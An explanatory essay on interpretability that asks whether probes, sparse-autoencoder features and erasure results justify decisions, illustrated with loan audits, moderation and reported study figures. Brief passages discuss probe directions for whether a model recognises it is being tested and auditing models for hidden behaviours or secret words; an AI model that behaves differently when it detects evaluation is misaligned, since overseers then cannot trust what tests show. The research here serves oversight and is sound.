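# Whether a Feature Found in a Model's Activations Is a Valid Basis for Decisions

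## What does it mean to find a feature, and who might rely on it?

A neural network is a computer program that uses a long series of arithmetic steps to turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a diagnosis or a next word. Engineers choose the general structure of the calculation, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts its constants, often billions of them, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody decides what any particular number inside the network should represent, so the field of interpretability tries to work this out after training.

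Interpretability researchers can often tell from a network's internal numbers whether a patient is old or young, or whether a sentence is true or false, even when nobody trained the network to report it. They call the pattern a feature and name it after the concept. Developers, auditors and regulators would like to act on such findings. People disagree about whether they should, partly because "we found a feature for X" can mean several different claims, which need quite different evidence.

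### Activations, layers and directions

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and uses it to compute a new list, which it passes on. These lists are the activations. The network computes them anew for each input, whereas the constants fixed in training stay the same. A language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, first splits text into words or pieces of words called tokens, and every token has its own list at every layer. In a small model, each list might hold 768 numbers.

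Most language models share a design called the transformer, in which each layer adds its results to the list it received instead of replacing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this running total as a shared channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. What an early layer adds can therefore still be there many layers further along, even if no later computation uses it.

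A list of 768 numbers fixes a point in a space of 768 dimensions, much as two numbers fix a point on a map. Just as we can measure how far north-east a town lies on a map, we can measure how far the activations h lie along a direction in this space. A direction is another list of 768 numbers, w, and we measure how far h lies along it with the dot product w·h, which we calculate by multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results.

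The simplest thing to read is a single entry in the list, a neuron, and early researchers started there. They found neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The best known, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, superposition, is that networks store more features than they have neurons, so features must share neurons. Most tools therefore work with directions that run across many neurons. That choice is under challenge again. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that single neurons are much more readable than researchers in the field came to believe.

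A feature is a pattern in the activations, often a direction, that varies with some property of the input and is named after that property. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the pattern must both predict a concept and be causally relevant to it. The stricter definition has some merit, but under it nobody could call a direction a feature until someone had intervened on it and observed the output, and people routinely name directions before then. The looser definition fits that practice and leaves open whether the pattern is causally relevant. Barez and colleagues also warn that a direction that works for a concept may be only one of several places where the model encodes it.

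### Reading a concept with a probe

The standard tool for finding a feature is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared probes to thermometers, because they take readings at many points in a network without changing it. They fitted probes to image classifiers layer by layer to find out whether information about some factor was present at each point. Language researchers had begun to fit similar classifiers by 2015.

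Take film reviews, and suppose the concept is whether the reviewer liked the film. A researcher collects a few thousand reviews with labels, runs each one through the model and saves the activations from one layer. The model itself stays frozen. The researcher then fits a formula with one weight per activation and one constant:

s(h) = w·h + b

Fitting means adjusting w and b until favourable reviews tend to get positive scores and unfavourable ones negative scores. With only three activations, h = (2, −1, 0.5), weights w = (1, 0, 2) and b = −1, the score would be 2 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 2. This is positive, so the probe would classify the review as favourable. The researcher now calls the direction w the "sentiment feature".

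There is a cruder way to get a direction, which needs no fitting at all. Average the activations over the favourable reviews, average them over the unfavourable ones, and subtract:

w = mean(h | favourable) − mean(h | unfavourable)

Setting b so that the score is zero halfway between the two averages turns this difference-of-means direction into a classifier as well.

Success on the reviews used for fitting proves very little. A linear probe on 768 activations has 769 adjustable constants, enough to separate almost any 769 examples without error, even with randomly assigned labels. So researchers set some examples aside and test the probe on those. Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, a course text on interpretability, suggests fitting on 80 per cent of the data, tuning on 10 per cent and testing on the remaining 10 per cent. A property is decodable if a probe can predict it on examples outside the fitting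 set.

Researchers often report the result of such a test as the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three favourable reviews score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unfavourable ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The favourable review scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC measures only ranking, so anyone who wants to act on the scores still has to choose a cut-off, which sets the balance between false alarms and misses.

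A linear probe is a simple formula, and a more powerful probe would often score better, but a linear probe tests for information in a more readily usable form. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference by printing a photograph of a lion twice, once as a picture and once as the raw code of a computer file. The code contains at least as much information, but only the picture would help someone who had to escape the lion. *Use and usability* (2026), a paper on the idea of representation across several sciences, gives two justifications for linear probes: complicated decoders can need prohibitive amounts of data, and a linear one may approximate what the next layer, or the next brain area, could itself pick up. The second justification depends on an assumption about the next stage, and for brains the paper gives reasons to think that assumption is too strict in some respects and too lax in others.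 A powerful probe may also work out the property itself from information that the model never combined.

### Features that nobody asked for

A probe needs labels, so it can only find concepts that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns from the activations alone. Its encoder turns h into a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder D approximates h by adding together one fixed direction for each non-zero entry, scaled by the size of that entry. Training minimises ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on the total size of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero. Because only a few directions are available for each input, they tend to correspond to patterns that recur in the data. Training doesn't name the entries, so a person or an automated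 pipeline names each one by collecting the passages on which it is largest and writing down what they have in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a one-layer language model and found features labelled as legal language, DNA sequences and Hebrew text, among others.

Researchers guess the label of such a feature from the examples that activate it most strongly, whereas a probe's label comes from whoever labelled the data. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the list of features is not unique, because the same activations can be decomposed in more than one way. A survey, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), describes another method, which starts from the model's behaviour. Researchers score the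 outputs for a concept, such as politeness, and search for the direction that gives the best score.

Probes and autoencoders read activations without changing them. To learn what a feature does, researchers intervene, changing the activations to see what happens to the output. Erasure removes the information about a property that a given class of probe could read. For one linear probe, it replaces h with h − (w·h/‖w‖²)w, so the probe returns the same score, b, for every input. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations, h + αw, to push the output towards the concept or, with a negative α, away from it. Activation patching copies activations from the model's run on one input into its run on another.

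### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose a bank has a model that takes in loan applications as text and produces a repayment score, and an auditor announces that the applicant's sex is a feature inside it. The announcement could amount to any of these:

1. The information is present. A probe can predict the applicant's sex from the activations on applications outside the fitting set.
2. The readout measures the named concept. The probe's score follows sex, and not something that merely tends to accompany it.
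3. The model uses it. The repayment score depends causally on the feature in ordinary operation.
4. The use is right. The bank is justified in letting the score depend on sex for this purpose.

Suppose most of the women in the auditor's sample are nurses and hardly any of the men are. A probe can then reach a high AUROC by detecting occupation. Information about sex is present, because occupation carries some of it, but the probe measures nursing and will classify male nurses as women. Occupation is here a nuisance attribute, a property distinct from the target concept but correlated with it. The auditor then draws a better sample, in which sex and occupation are unrelated, and the probe does track sex. The model may still compute its score from income and debts alone, in which case it represents sex as a result of processing names and pronouns but doesn't use it in the score. If instead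 scores drop when the feature moves towards "woman", the model does use the feature, and that use is wrong. Sex is a protected attribute, a characteristic on which the law restricts decisions, and in many countries a bank may not base lending on it, however well it predicts repayment.

Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, give part of this a mathematical form. Write φ for the activations and M for the property. The activations encode M if the mutual information I(φ; M), a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, exceeds some threshold above zero. Almost any correlate of M will do for that, which is why the probe that picked up nursing passes. A family of probes decodes M if at least one of its members predicts M with an average error below a set tolerance. And a classifier f uses M if

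P(f | do(M = m₁)) ≠ P(f | do(M = m₂))

for some pair of values, where "do" means that someone sets M by intervention and does not merely observe it.

They use two small examples to show that φ can carry information about M that a readout cannot decode, and that a readout can decode M even when the classifier doesn't use it. In the first, M is a number drawn from a bell curve centered on zero, and φ holds only its square. Someone who sees 9 knows that M is 3 or −3 but not which, so φ carries information about M, yet no readout has a smaller average squared error than always answering zero. In the second, φ holds two unrelated numbers, M and Z, and the classifier outputs the sign of Z. A readout can recover M perfectly by taking the first number, but changing M never changes the output.

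A linear probe can also fail on a property that the model does use, if the model stores it in a form that no direction captures. The four claims therefore don't have to be established in order. A low score is evidence against that kind of probe at that layer, but it doesn't show that the information is missing.

Philosophers have asked what more it takes for a pattern to represent something. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria: the pattern carries information about the property, the rest of the network uses that information, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. The use also has to be of the right kind. *Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates this with a map of Toronto: someone who navigates by the map uses its information about the streets, while someone who soaks up spilled milk with it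 does not, although the map makes a difference in both cases. Hu and colleagues similarly distinguish causal relevance from causal role: disturbing a feature can change an output without making clear what the feature was doing. These accounts concern a feature's presence, its measurement and its use within the network. Whether it is right to base a decision on the feature depends on the purpose, the law and the people affected, which nobody can determine from activations.

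### Who relies on the feature

A model relies on a feature when it bases its output on that feature. For example, a spam filter does this if it moves a message to the junk folder because an internal pattern representing requests for bank details is strongly active. The filter would work the same way whether or not a researcher had examined its internals.

People rely on a feature when they act on a reading of it. Suppose a school gives its pupils a homework chatbot and runs a probe for signs of distress on the chatbot's activations. One evening the score is high, and a teacher phones the pupil's parents. The case for calling depends on whether the probe measures distress rather than, say, late-night typing, and whether the school is entitled to monitor the chats and phone parents. It hardly matters here whether the chatbot's replies depend on the distress feature.

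Much safety work is of this second sort. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, for instance, Shone and Dunlap (2026) test neurons as detectors of harmful text and as aids for an auditor looking for hidden behaviours in a model. Barez and colleagues accept probes for early detection and for auditing what sensitive information a model encodes, but they consider it a misuse to judge a model's safety by probe results. This seems to be because a verdict on safety is a prediction about what the model will do, which depends on the features the model uses.

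An accusation of discrimination concerns what the model does with the applicant's sex, so the bank's auditor, too, needs evidence of use, which a probe does not supply. With only a sound probe, the auditor could still report the narrower finding that the bank's system can recover the sex of applicants who never stated it, which may be awkward for the bank.

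## Does an accurate probe measure the concept it is named after?

The bank auditor's probe for sex actually detected nursing, and its high accuracy did not reveal the problem. A probe can also mislead without a correlated attribute. Language researchers worried early on that a probe might learn to compute a property itself, and that they would wrongly credit the model with it.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

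Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict each word's part of speech from a model's activations. Most English words usually keep to one part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word from the activations only needs to memorise that "table" is a noun, "eat" is a verb, and so on. Testing the probe on new sentences doesn't expose this, because they mostly use the same words.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe could memorise. They used probes to predict 45 parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For comparison, they also gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random, so that "table" might always count as an adverb. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can only get them right by memorising. They called predicting the random labels a control task, and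 defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real labels and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26 points. A small neural network with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes look equally good if judged only by accuracy on the real labels. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered the network's accuracy on the random labels to 80.6 per cent but barely lowered it on the real ones. ELMo's first layer beat its second by 0.6 points on real accuracy but trailed it by 5.4 on selectivity, possibly because a probe can identify words more easily from the first layer.

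*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because a plain lookup table, with no learned parameters, is an optimal solution to them. Control tasks also remove the ambiguity of real language, in which "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy drops substantially when a randomly initialised model replaces the trained one. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, and selectivity can't cleanly separate their effects. Low selectivity is still a useful warning, because a probe that does almost as well on random labels as on real ones gives little evidence about grammar. Researchers continue to use selectivity, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

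Hewitt and Liang meant control tasks to complement an older check, the untrained baseline, in which the researcher fits the same kind of probe to a network whose weights are still random. Such a network passes on its input in scrambled form, so a probe can often recover much of it. If the probe does equally well there, the researcher has no grounds for saying that the model learned the concept in training. The information may still be present, so a bank worried about leaking its applicants' sex would still have reason to worry.

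Even a probe that memorises nothing can detect words when it is meant to detect grammar, because the two are so closely correlated. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by predicting the activations from a list of known properties, then dropping one property at a time and measuring how much worse the prediction gets. If grammar added nothing beyond the words, dropping it would not worsen the prediction. In the text and speech models tested, grammar and vocabulary each made a separate contribution, so the suspicion that grammar probes detect only words was only partly justified. The method also helps prevent a common misreading of probe accuracy. In one speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent, but this does not mean that the speaker's identity shapes the activations more.

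### Two scores with the same accuracy

The problem with correlated attributes doesn't depend on how powerful the probe is. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives an example that needs no network at all. Let T be the target concept, say whether a restaurant review praises the service, and let N be a nuisance attribute, whether it praises the food. Both are 1 for praise and 0 for complaint. Now compare two scores:

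s₁ = T

s₂ = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1

With α = 0.6 the four kinds of review get these scores:

| Service | Food | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Bad | 0 | 0 |
| Bad | Good | 0 | 0.6 |
| Good | Bad | 1 | 1 |
| Good | Good | 1 | 1.6 |

Both scores rank every review that praises the service above every review that complains about it, so both have an AUROC of 1 on any sample. But if someone rewrites a review to praise the food without changing what it says about the service, s₁ stays the same and s₂ rises by 0.6.

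Suppose half of a restaurant's reviews praise the service every month, and a new chef raises the share that praise the food from 20 to 80 per cent. The average of s₁ stays at 0.5, but the average of s₂ rises from 0.62 to 0.98. A manager who used s₂ to measure service would wrongly conclude that the service had improved.

If α is greater than 1, the "service" score gives food more weight than service, so it ranks a review with bad service and good food above one with good service and bad food. These errors lower the AUROC, but only slightly if such reviews are rare. Suppose food and service agree in 90 per cent of good-service reviews and 90 per cent of bad-service reviews. A random pair of one good-service and one bad-service review will then be in the wrong order only if food and service disagree in both, which happens in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of pairs. With α = 1.5, the score gives food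 50 per cent more weight than service but still has an AUROC of 0.99. On a sample where food and service are unrelated, its AUROC would fall to 0.75.

### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Psychologists faced this problem long before probes existed, because they also measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) set out the idea of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the unobservable quality, or construct, that its users take it to measure. Jacobs and Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) brought the idea into computing.

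Two kinds of evidence matter most for probes. Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same construct. If a new mathematics test is good, pupils who do well on it should also tend to do well on older mathematics tests. Discriminant evidence shows that the score doesn't follow some other construct. A mathematics test made up of long word problems, for example, might partly measure reading. Good readers are often good at mathematics, so we should expect some correlation between the test and reading ability. The test has a problem if, among pupils who are equally good at mathematics, the better readers score higher.

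Accuracy on labelled examples is convergent evidence, since the labels are another measure of the concept. It is also discriminant evidence only if the sample includes cases where the concept and its correlates differ. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, lists several other kinds of validity from Jacobs and Wallach, including predictive validity and content validity, which is whether a measure covers all relevant aspects of the construct. A reliable measure gives stable scores, but it can still measure the wrong thing.

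### Changing the nuisance and nothing else

Klein collected discriminant evidence for probes by editing texts so that only the nuisance changed, then checking whether the probe's score changed. Klein tested four pairs of target and nuisance: service and food in restaurant reviews, occupation (surgeon or nurse) and gender in short biographies, and negative sentiment in Amazon reviews, paired once with negation words such as "not" and once with first-person words such as "I". For each pair, Klein fitted 70 standard linear probes on each of two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using several fitting methods at seven depths.

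The restaurant reviews came with edits by crowd workers. For the other texts, a language model made the edits, for instance by swapping pronouns and first names in a biography or changing "doesn't work" to "fails". Klein used two language models to check each edit and kept it only if both rated the target as unchanged and the text as no less fluent. Klein used a word list to confirm that the nuisance had changed in the Amazon reviews, and used the two models to confirm it elsewhere. Because any edit might change a score slightly, Klein also made placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms.

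Nuisance sensitivity is the average change in the score when only the nuisance changes, divided by the average gap in score between the two target classes. A value of 0 means that changing the nuisance doesn't move the score on average. A value of 1 means that rewriting the food sentence moves the "service" score, on average, as much as the gap between bad and good service. The table gives the range of nuisance sensitivity among probes trained on texts in which target and nuisance agreed 90 per cent of the time. It includes only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, within a margin of 0.01.

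| Target | Nuisance | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | Food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative sentiment | Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative sentiment | First person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

Placebo edits typically changed the scores by only 0.01 to 0.06. The best restaurant probe for service on Qwen had an AUROC of 0.966. But on reviews where food and service disagreed, the probes that came within 0.01 of that figure had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.69, not far from the 0.5 expected from guessing.

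Picking the most accurate probe does not help either. Among reasonably accurate probes, the rank correlation between AUROC and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 for the restaurant reviews to +0.38 for the biographies, both on Gemma. More accurate probes tended to be less sensitive to the nuisance on the reviews but more sensitive on the biographies, and someone with only the AUROCs could not tell which case applied. Convergent evidence was not enough either. Every near-best restaurant probe responded almost fully or more than fully when the edit changed the service (0.84 to 1.19), but sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

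Most of the contamination seems to come from the examples used to fit the probes. Of the two Amazon nuisances, negation is naturally more common in negative reviews (64 per cent, against 30 per cent of positive ones), while first-person words are about equally common in both. But when Klein selected training texts in which each nuisance went with negative sentiment 90 per cent of the time, the probes picked up first-person wording at least as much as negation. When target and nuisance were uncorrelated in the training texts, the average shift mostly disappeared for the biographies and the Amazon reviews. It shrank for the restaurant reviews too, but food edits still moved individual scores in both directions, by a median of 0.25 of the class gap on Qwen. Qwen's activation directions for service and food point partly the same way, so a probe for one tends to pick up some of the other even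 from balanced data.

A developer who has labels for the nuisance can fairly easily reduce sensitivity to it by choosing the probe that does best on examples where target and nuisance disagree. On Qwen, this lowered the average sensitivity to gender from 0.22 to 0.13, while AUROC fell by 0.001. When the candidates also included probes from which Klein had erased the nuisance direction, the average sensitivity fell to 0.03. For the restaurant reviews, the same steps lowered average sensitivity to the nuisance from 0.69 to 0.54 and then to 0.34, so erasure did not solve the problem there.

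In an extra experiment, Klein fitted toxicity probes to online comments in which the toxic ones usually mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people and the others usually did not. The most accurate of these probes tended to rate harmless comments about those groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither group. A moderator who relied on such a score would silence the wrong people, and an accuracy test on similar data would not reveal the problem.

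The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The restaurant figures are the most striking, but they come from only 86 edits that passed both judges, and few of the restaurant probes met the strict test of equal accuracy. The placebo edits for those reviews were also smaller than the crowd workers' rewrites. The two judges often disagreed, and other language models rated 12 to 22 per cent of the accepted negation edits as faulty. Klein selected texts to produce the 90 per cent agreement, which matches the real association between gender and occupation in the biographies but is artificial for first-person wording. However, the ranking of the probes barely changed under looser filters, and the central finding requires only that equally accurate probes differ, not that any one figure be exact. Klein tested only linear probes on two models, with one named nuisance at a time, so a probe that passes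 may still follow an attribute that nobody edited.

### When the wording of the prompt sets the direction

Difference-of-means directions have a further weakness when a researcher writes the prompts for the purpose, because the same prompts could have been worded differently. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how much the wording matters for directions meant to show whether a model recognises a test. Noël wrote six framings that announced an evaluation and six that suggested ordinary use, wrapped them around identical task texts, and built a direction from each of the 36 pairs of opposing framings.

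Two directions built from the same pair of framings, using separate halves of the tasks, were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Directions from different pairs of framings had a similarity of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. A researcher who checked a direction by repeating the procedure on new tasks would find it very reliable and would not notice that another wording gives a quite different direction.

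Conclusions about the models also changed with the wording. Across four Qwen models of different sizes, the score rose with size for 21 of the 36 directions and fell for the other 15. The choice of model accounted for just 0.8 per cent of the variation in Noël's scores. Because the models' order changed with the wording, averaging over many wordings would help considerably, but adding test items would hardly help. The 0.8 per cent figure comes from four models in one family. Two other families showed the same pattern, but with different magnitudes.

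Noël also ran a version of the control task, using an earlier study's procedure but randomly flipping which prompt in each pair counted as the positive one, which makes the resulting direction meaningless. These directions reached between 70 and 116 per cent of the scores that the study had published. The test set contrasted multiple-choice questions with real user requests, and a classifier that only counted words, with no access to any model, separated the two with an AUROC of 0.993. These results don't rule out that models represent being in a test. About 27 per cent of the variance in the directions was common to all the wordings, and that shared part may well be real.

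*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes for distinguishing true from false statements pointed in similar directions when the instructions were worded differently. Whether the prompt had an instruction at all made a larger difference. Probes fitted to bare statements did not transfer consistently to prompts that asked whether the statement was correct, although they transferred better for arithmetic than for facts.

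More elaborate readers can also miss a concept that is there. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions in plain words about another model's activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained models to hint at a secret word, such as "leaf", without saying it. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model's activations named the secret word 94 per cent of the time, while oracles trained on a model with the same secret named it 35 per cent of the time. A linear probe could still find the word inside an oracle that failed to name it, so the word was present but the oracle did not report it.

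### Do the labels of autoencoder features hold up?

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats the label of an autoencoder feature as a hypothesis. It counts a few examples that fit the label as weak evidence. Correct predictions on unseen passages, both ones that should activate the feature and ones that shouldn't, are moderate evidence. Tests on deliberately confusing passages and comparisons with similar features provide stronger evidence. Automated pipelines commonly aim for moderate evidence by having one language model write the label and another use it to predict where the feature will be active.

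A feature can have a very good label score and still fail to activate on many passages that fit its label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, showed a language model passages that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of these also activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with very good label scores, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The failed passages were fair tests, because people who compared them with the originals judged 79 per cent indistinguishable in kind, close to the 83 per cent for passages that did activate the feature.

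The six per cent failure rate is modest, but Tian and colleagues measured it after excluding most of that autoencoder's features as too rare or too dependent on context. Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders got larger. One known cause of low sensitivity is that a specific feature can displace a general one, so that a feature for mathematics doesn't activate when a feature for algebra does. Anyone who uses a "harmful request" feature as an alarm should therefore not treat its inactivity as a sign that a request is safe.

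Labels can also fit too many features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features in two language models that experts had labelled by hand, using only 235 different labels. 82.1 per cent of the features shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone named 101 features, some of which, according to the experts' notes, were active mainly in algebra or in scientific text. Each of these labels may be true, and sharing them is harmless if someone only wants to know whether a model distinguishes plurals, but it is a problem for someone who wants to switch off "the" plural feature or who reports that the model used it. The usual scoring doesn't detect this problem because it doesn't test whether the label would fit a neighbouring feature equally well.

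It is less certain that there is a definite list of features to label. Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers can produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30 per cent of the features were shared between runs for an autoencoder with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that features were more stable on a smaller model, GPT-2, with an autoencoder about an eighth the size. They trained 96 of these autoencoders, and on average a feature had a close match in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Many features recurred nearly every time, while a smaller group almost never did.

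The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction of the activations, while the unstable ones more often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. But as a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activation space in each run. The runs seem to describe that region using different sets of directions, much as a position on a map can be given by its distance north and east or by its distance north-east and north-west, with neither pair being the true one. An auditor could reasonably rely more on a feature that recurs across runs than on one seen in a single run, although recurrence doesn't show whether the feature's label is correct.

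Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders recover the right features by generating artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, three of the four types of autoencoder accounted for 71 per cent of the variance in the activations but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. On real language models, autoencoders with parts held at or near random values scored 0.87 for the interpretability of their features, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. This comparison is a little weaker as evidence against autoencoders because one of the restricted versions could still learn considerably, with directions free to turn up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points. Even so, an interpretability score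 of 0.9 can't be good evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features if a partly random one scores nearly the same.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with randomised parameters. In many settings, the labels given to features predicted their activations about as well in the random copies, which had learned nothing about language. This is probably because a random network's activations still carry information about which word it received. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that the label "the word however" predicts well, even though the feature reflects the text rather than anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues don't conclude that features from trained models are meaningless. In the later layers of trained models,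 features responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features in the random copies stayed tied to one word or a few. Counting the different words that activate a feature can thus reveal a difference that the label scores miss.

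## Does the model use the information that a probe can read?

Even if a probe passes every measurement test, so that its score tracks the named concept and nothing else, the model may not use that information. An example with only two activations shows how this can happen.

### A perfect probe for something that makes no difference

Suppose a network has only two activations at some layer, x₁ and x₂, and outputs their sum. The attribute of interest is whether x₁ is larger than x₂. A linear probe with weights w = (1, −1) computes x₁ − x₂, which is positive exactly when the attribute is present, so the probe never makes a mistake. Steering along its direction turns the activations into (x₁ + α, x₂ − α), and the output becomes

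(x₁ + α) + (x₂ − α) = x₁ + x₂

which is what it was before. With activations (3, 1), for instance, the probe's score is 2 and the output is 4. Steering with α = −2 gives (1, 3), so the score changes to −2 and the attribute flips, but the output is still 4. Erasing the probe's direction gives (2, 2), which also adds up to 4.

Ordinary data can hide the fact that the network never computes the difference between x₁ and x₂. If x₁ varies far more than x₂, the sum and the difference both mostly follow x₁, so inputs with the attribute will tend to get higher outputs. An auditor who compared inputs with and without the attribute would see a large gap in outputs.

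A less accurate probe can lead to the opposite mistake. Suppose a researcher's probe uses only x₁. If x₁ and x₂ vary independently and follow the same bell curve, this probe is right 75 per cent of the time. Steering along its direction, (1, 0), raises the output by exactly the amount added, so the researcher might conclude that the network uses the attribute. But the steering changed both the sum and the difference, and only the sum affects the output. Directions fitted to real activations are never exactly right, so this mistake is easy to make.

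### Why networks hold information they don't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks encode a property that cannot help with their task. The networks judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one experiment, they trained the networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgement. They then froze the networks and fitted probes for tense on ordinary sentences. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 82.9 per cent when the same type of network was trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses.

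Most of the information the probe read seems to have come from the word vectors, which are lists of numbers representing each word, learned earlier from a large body of text. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, the accuracy of the tense probe fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. In artificial tasks, networks also encoded properties well above chance when those properties were random noise with respect to the task. The networks were small, and the automatic tense labels matched the reference labels only about 89 per cent of the time. The filtered pairs therefore probably still varied a little in tense, but that variation could hardly explain why the two accuracies were almost equal.

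The result still matters because developers often adapt a general model to a specific purpose. A loan model built on a general language model will probably carry information about an applicant's sex, because the general model needed it to choose between "he" and "she". Finding that information with a probe doesn't show that the loan model uses it in its decisions. Likewise, a probe that can read a patient's race from a chest X-ray model doesn't show that the model uses race.

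Activations can also contain information before the model can express it. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) follows Pythia-6.9B, a language model, through its training. Early on, a probe could read from the activations whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, but the model's choice of verb did not yet reflect this. The probe and the output layer read the activations along different directions, as in the two-number example, and the model began to express the information once the directions lined up.

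### Erasing a property and checking the output

If a model uses a property, removing the information about it should damage the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a test and applied it to BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. They proceeded as follows:

1. Fit a linear probe that predicts the property from BERT's final activations.
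2. Remove the directions that the probe reads.
3. Fit a new probe to what remains, and repeat until the best new probe is within one percentage point of always guessing the commonest label.
4. Pass the altered activations to BERT's output layer and count how often it still predicts the right word.

The first three steps are a method called iterative nullspace projection. They must be repeated because removing the information one probe reads often leaves information that another probe can read. Any large change to the activations might harm the output, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

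The table shows the results when BERT could see the word it had to predict. Before any removal, it was right about 94 per cent of the time. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
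| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could read where phrases start and end, but erasing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Erasing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions, which is good evidence that the output layer depends on that information or on something closely tied to it. The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker, because erasing them meant removing 738 of 768 directions, and removing that many at random did nearly as much damage.

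Elazar and colleagues also restored the erased property as a separate input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered to 92.7 per cent for the 45 parts of speech but only to 73.8 per cent for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had destroyed other information too.

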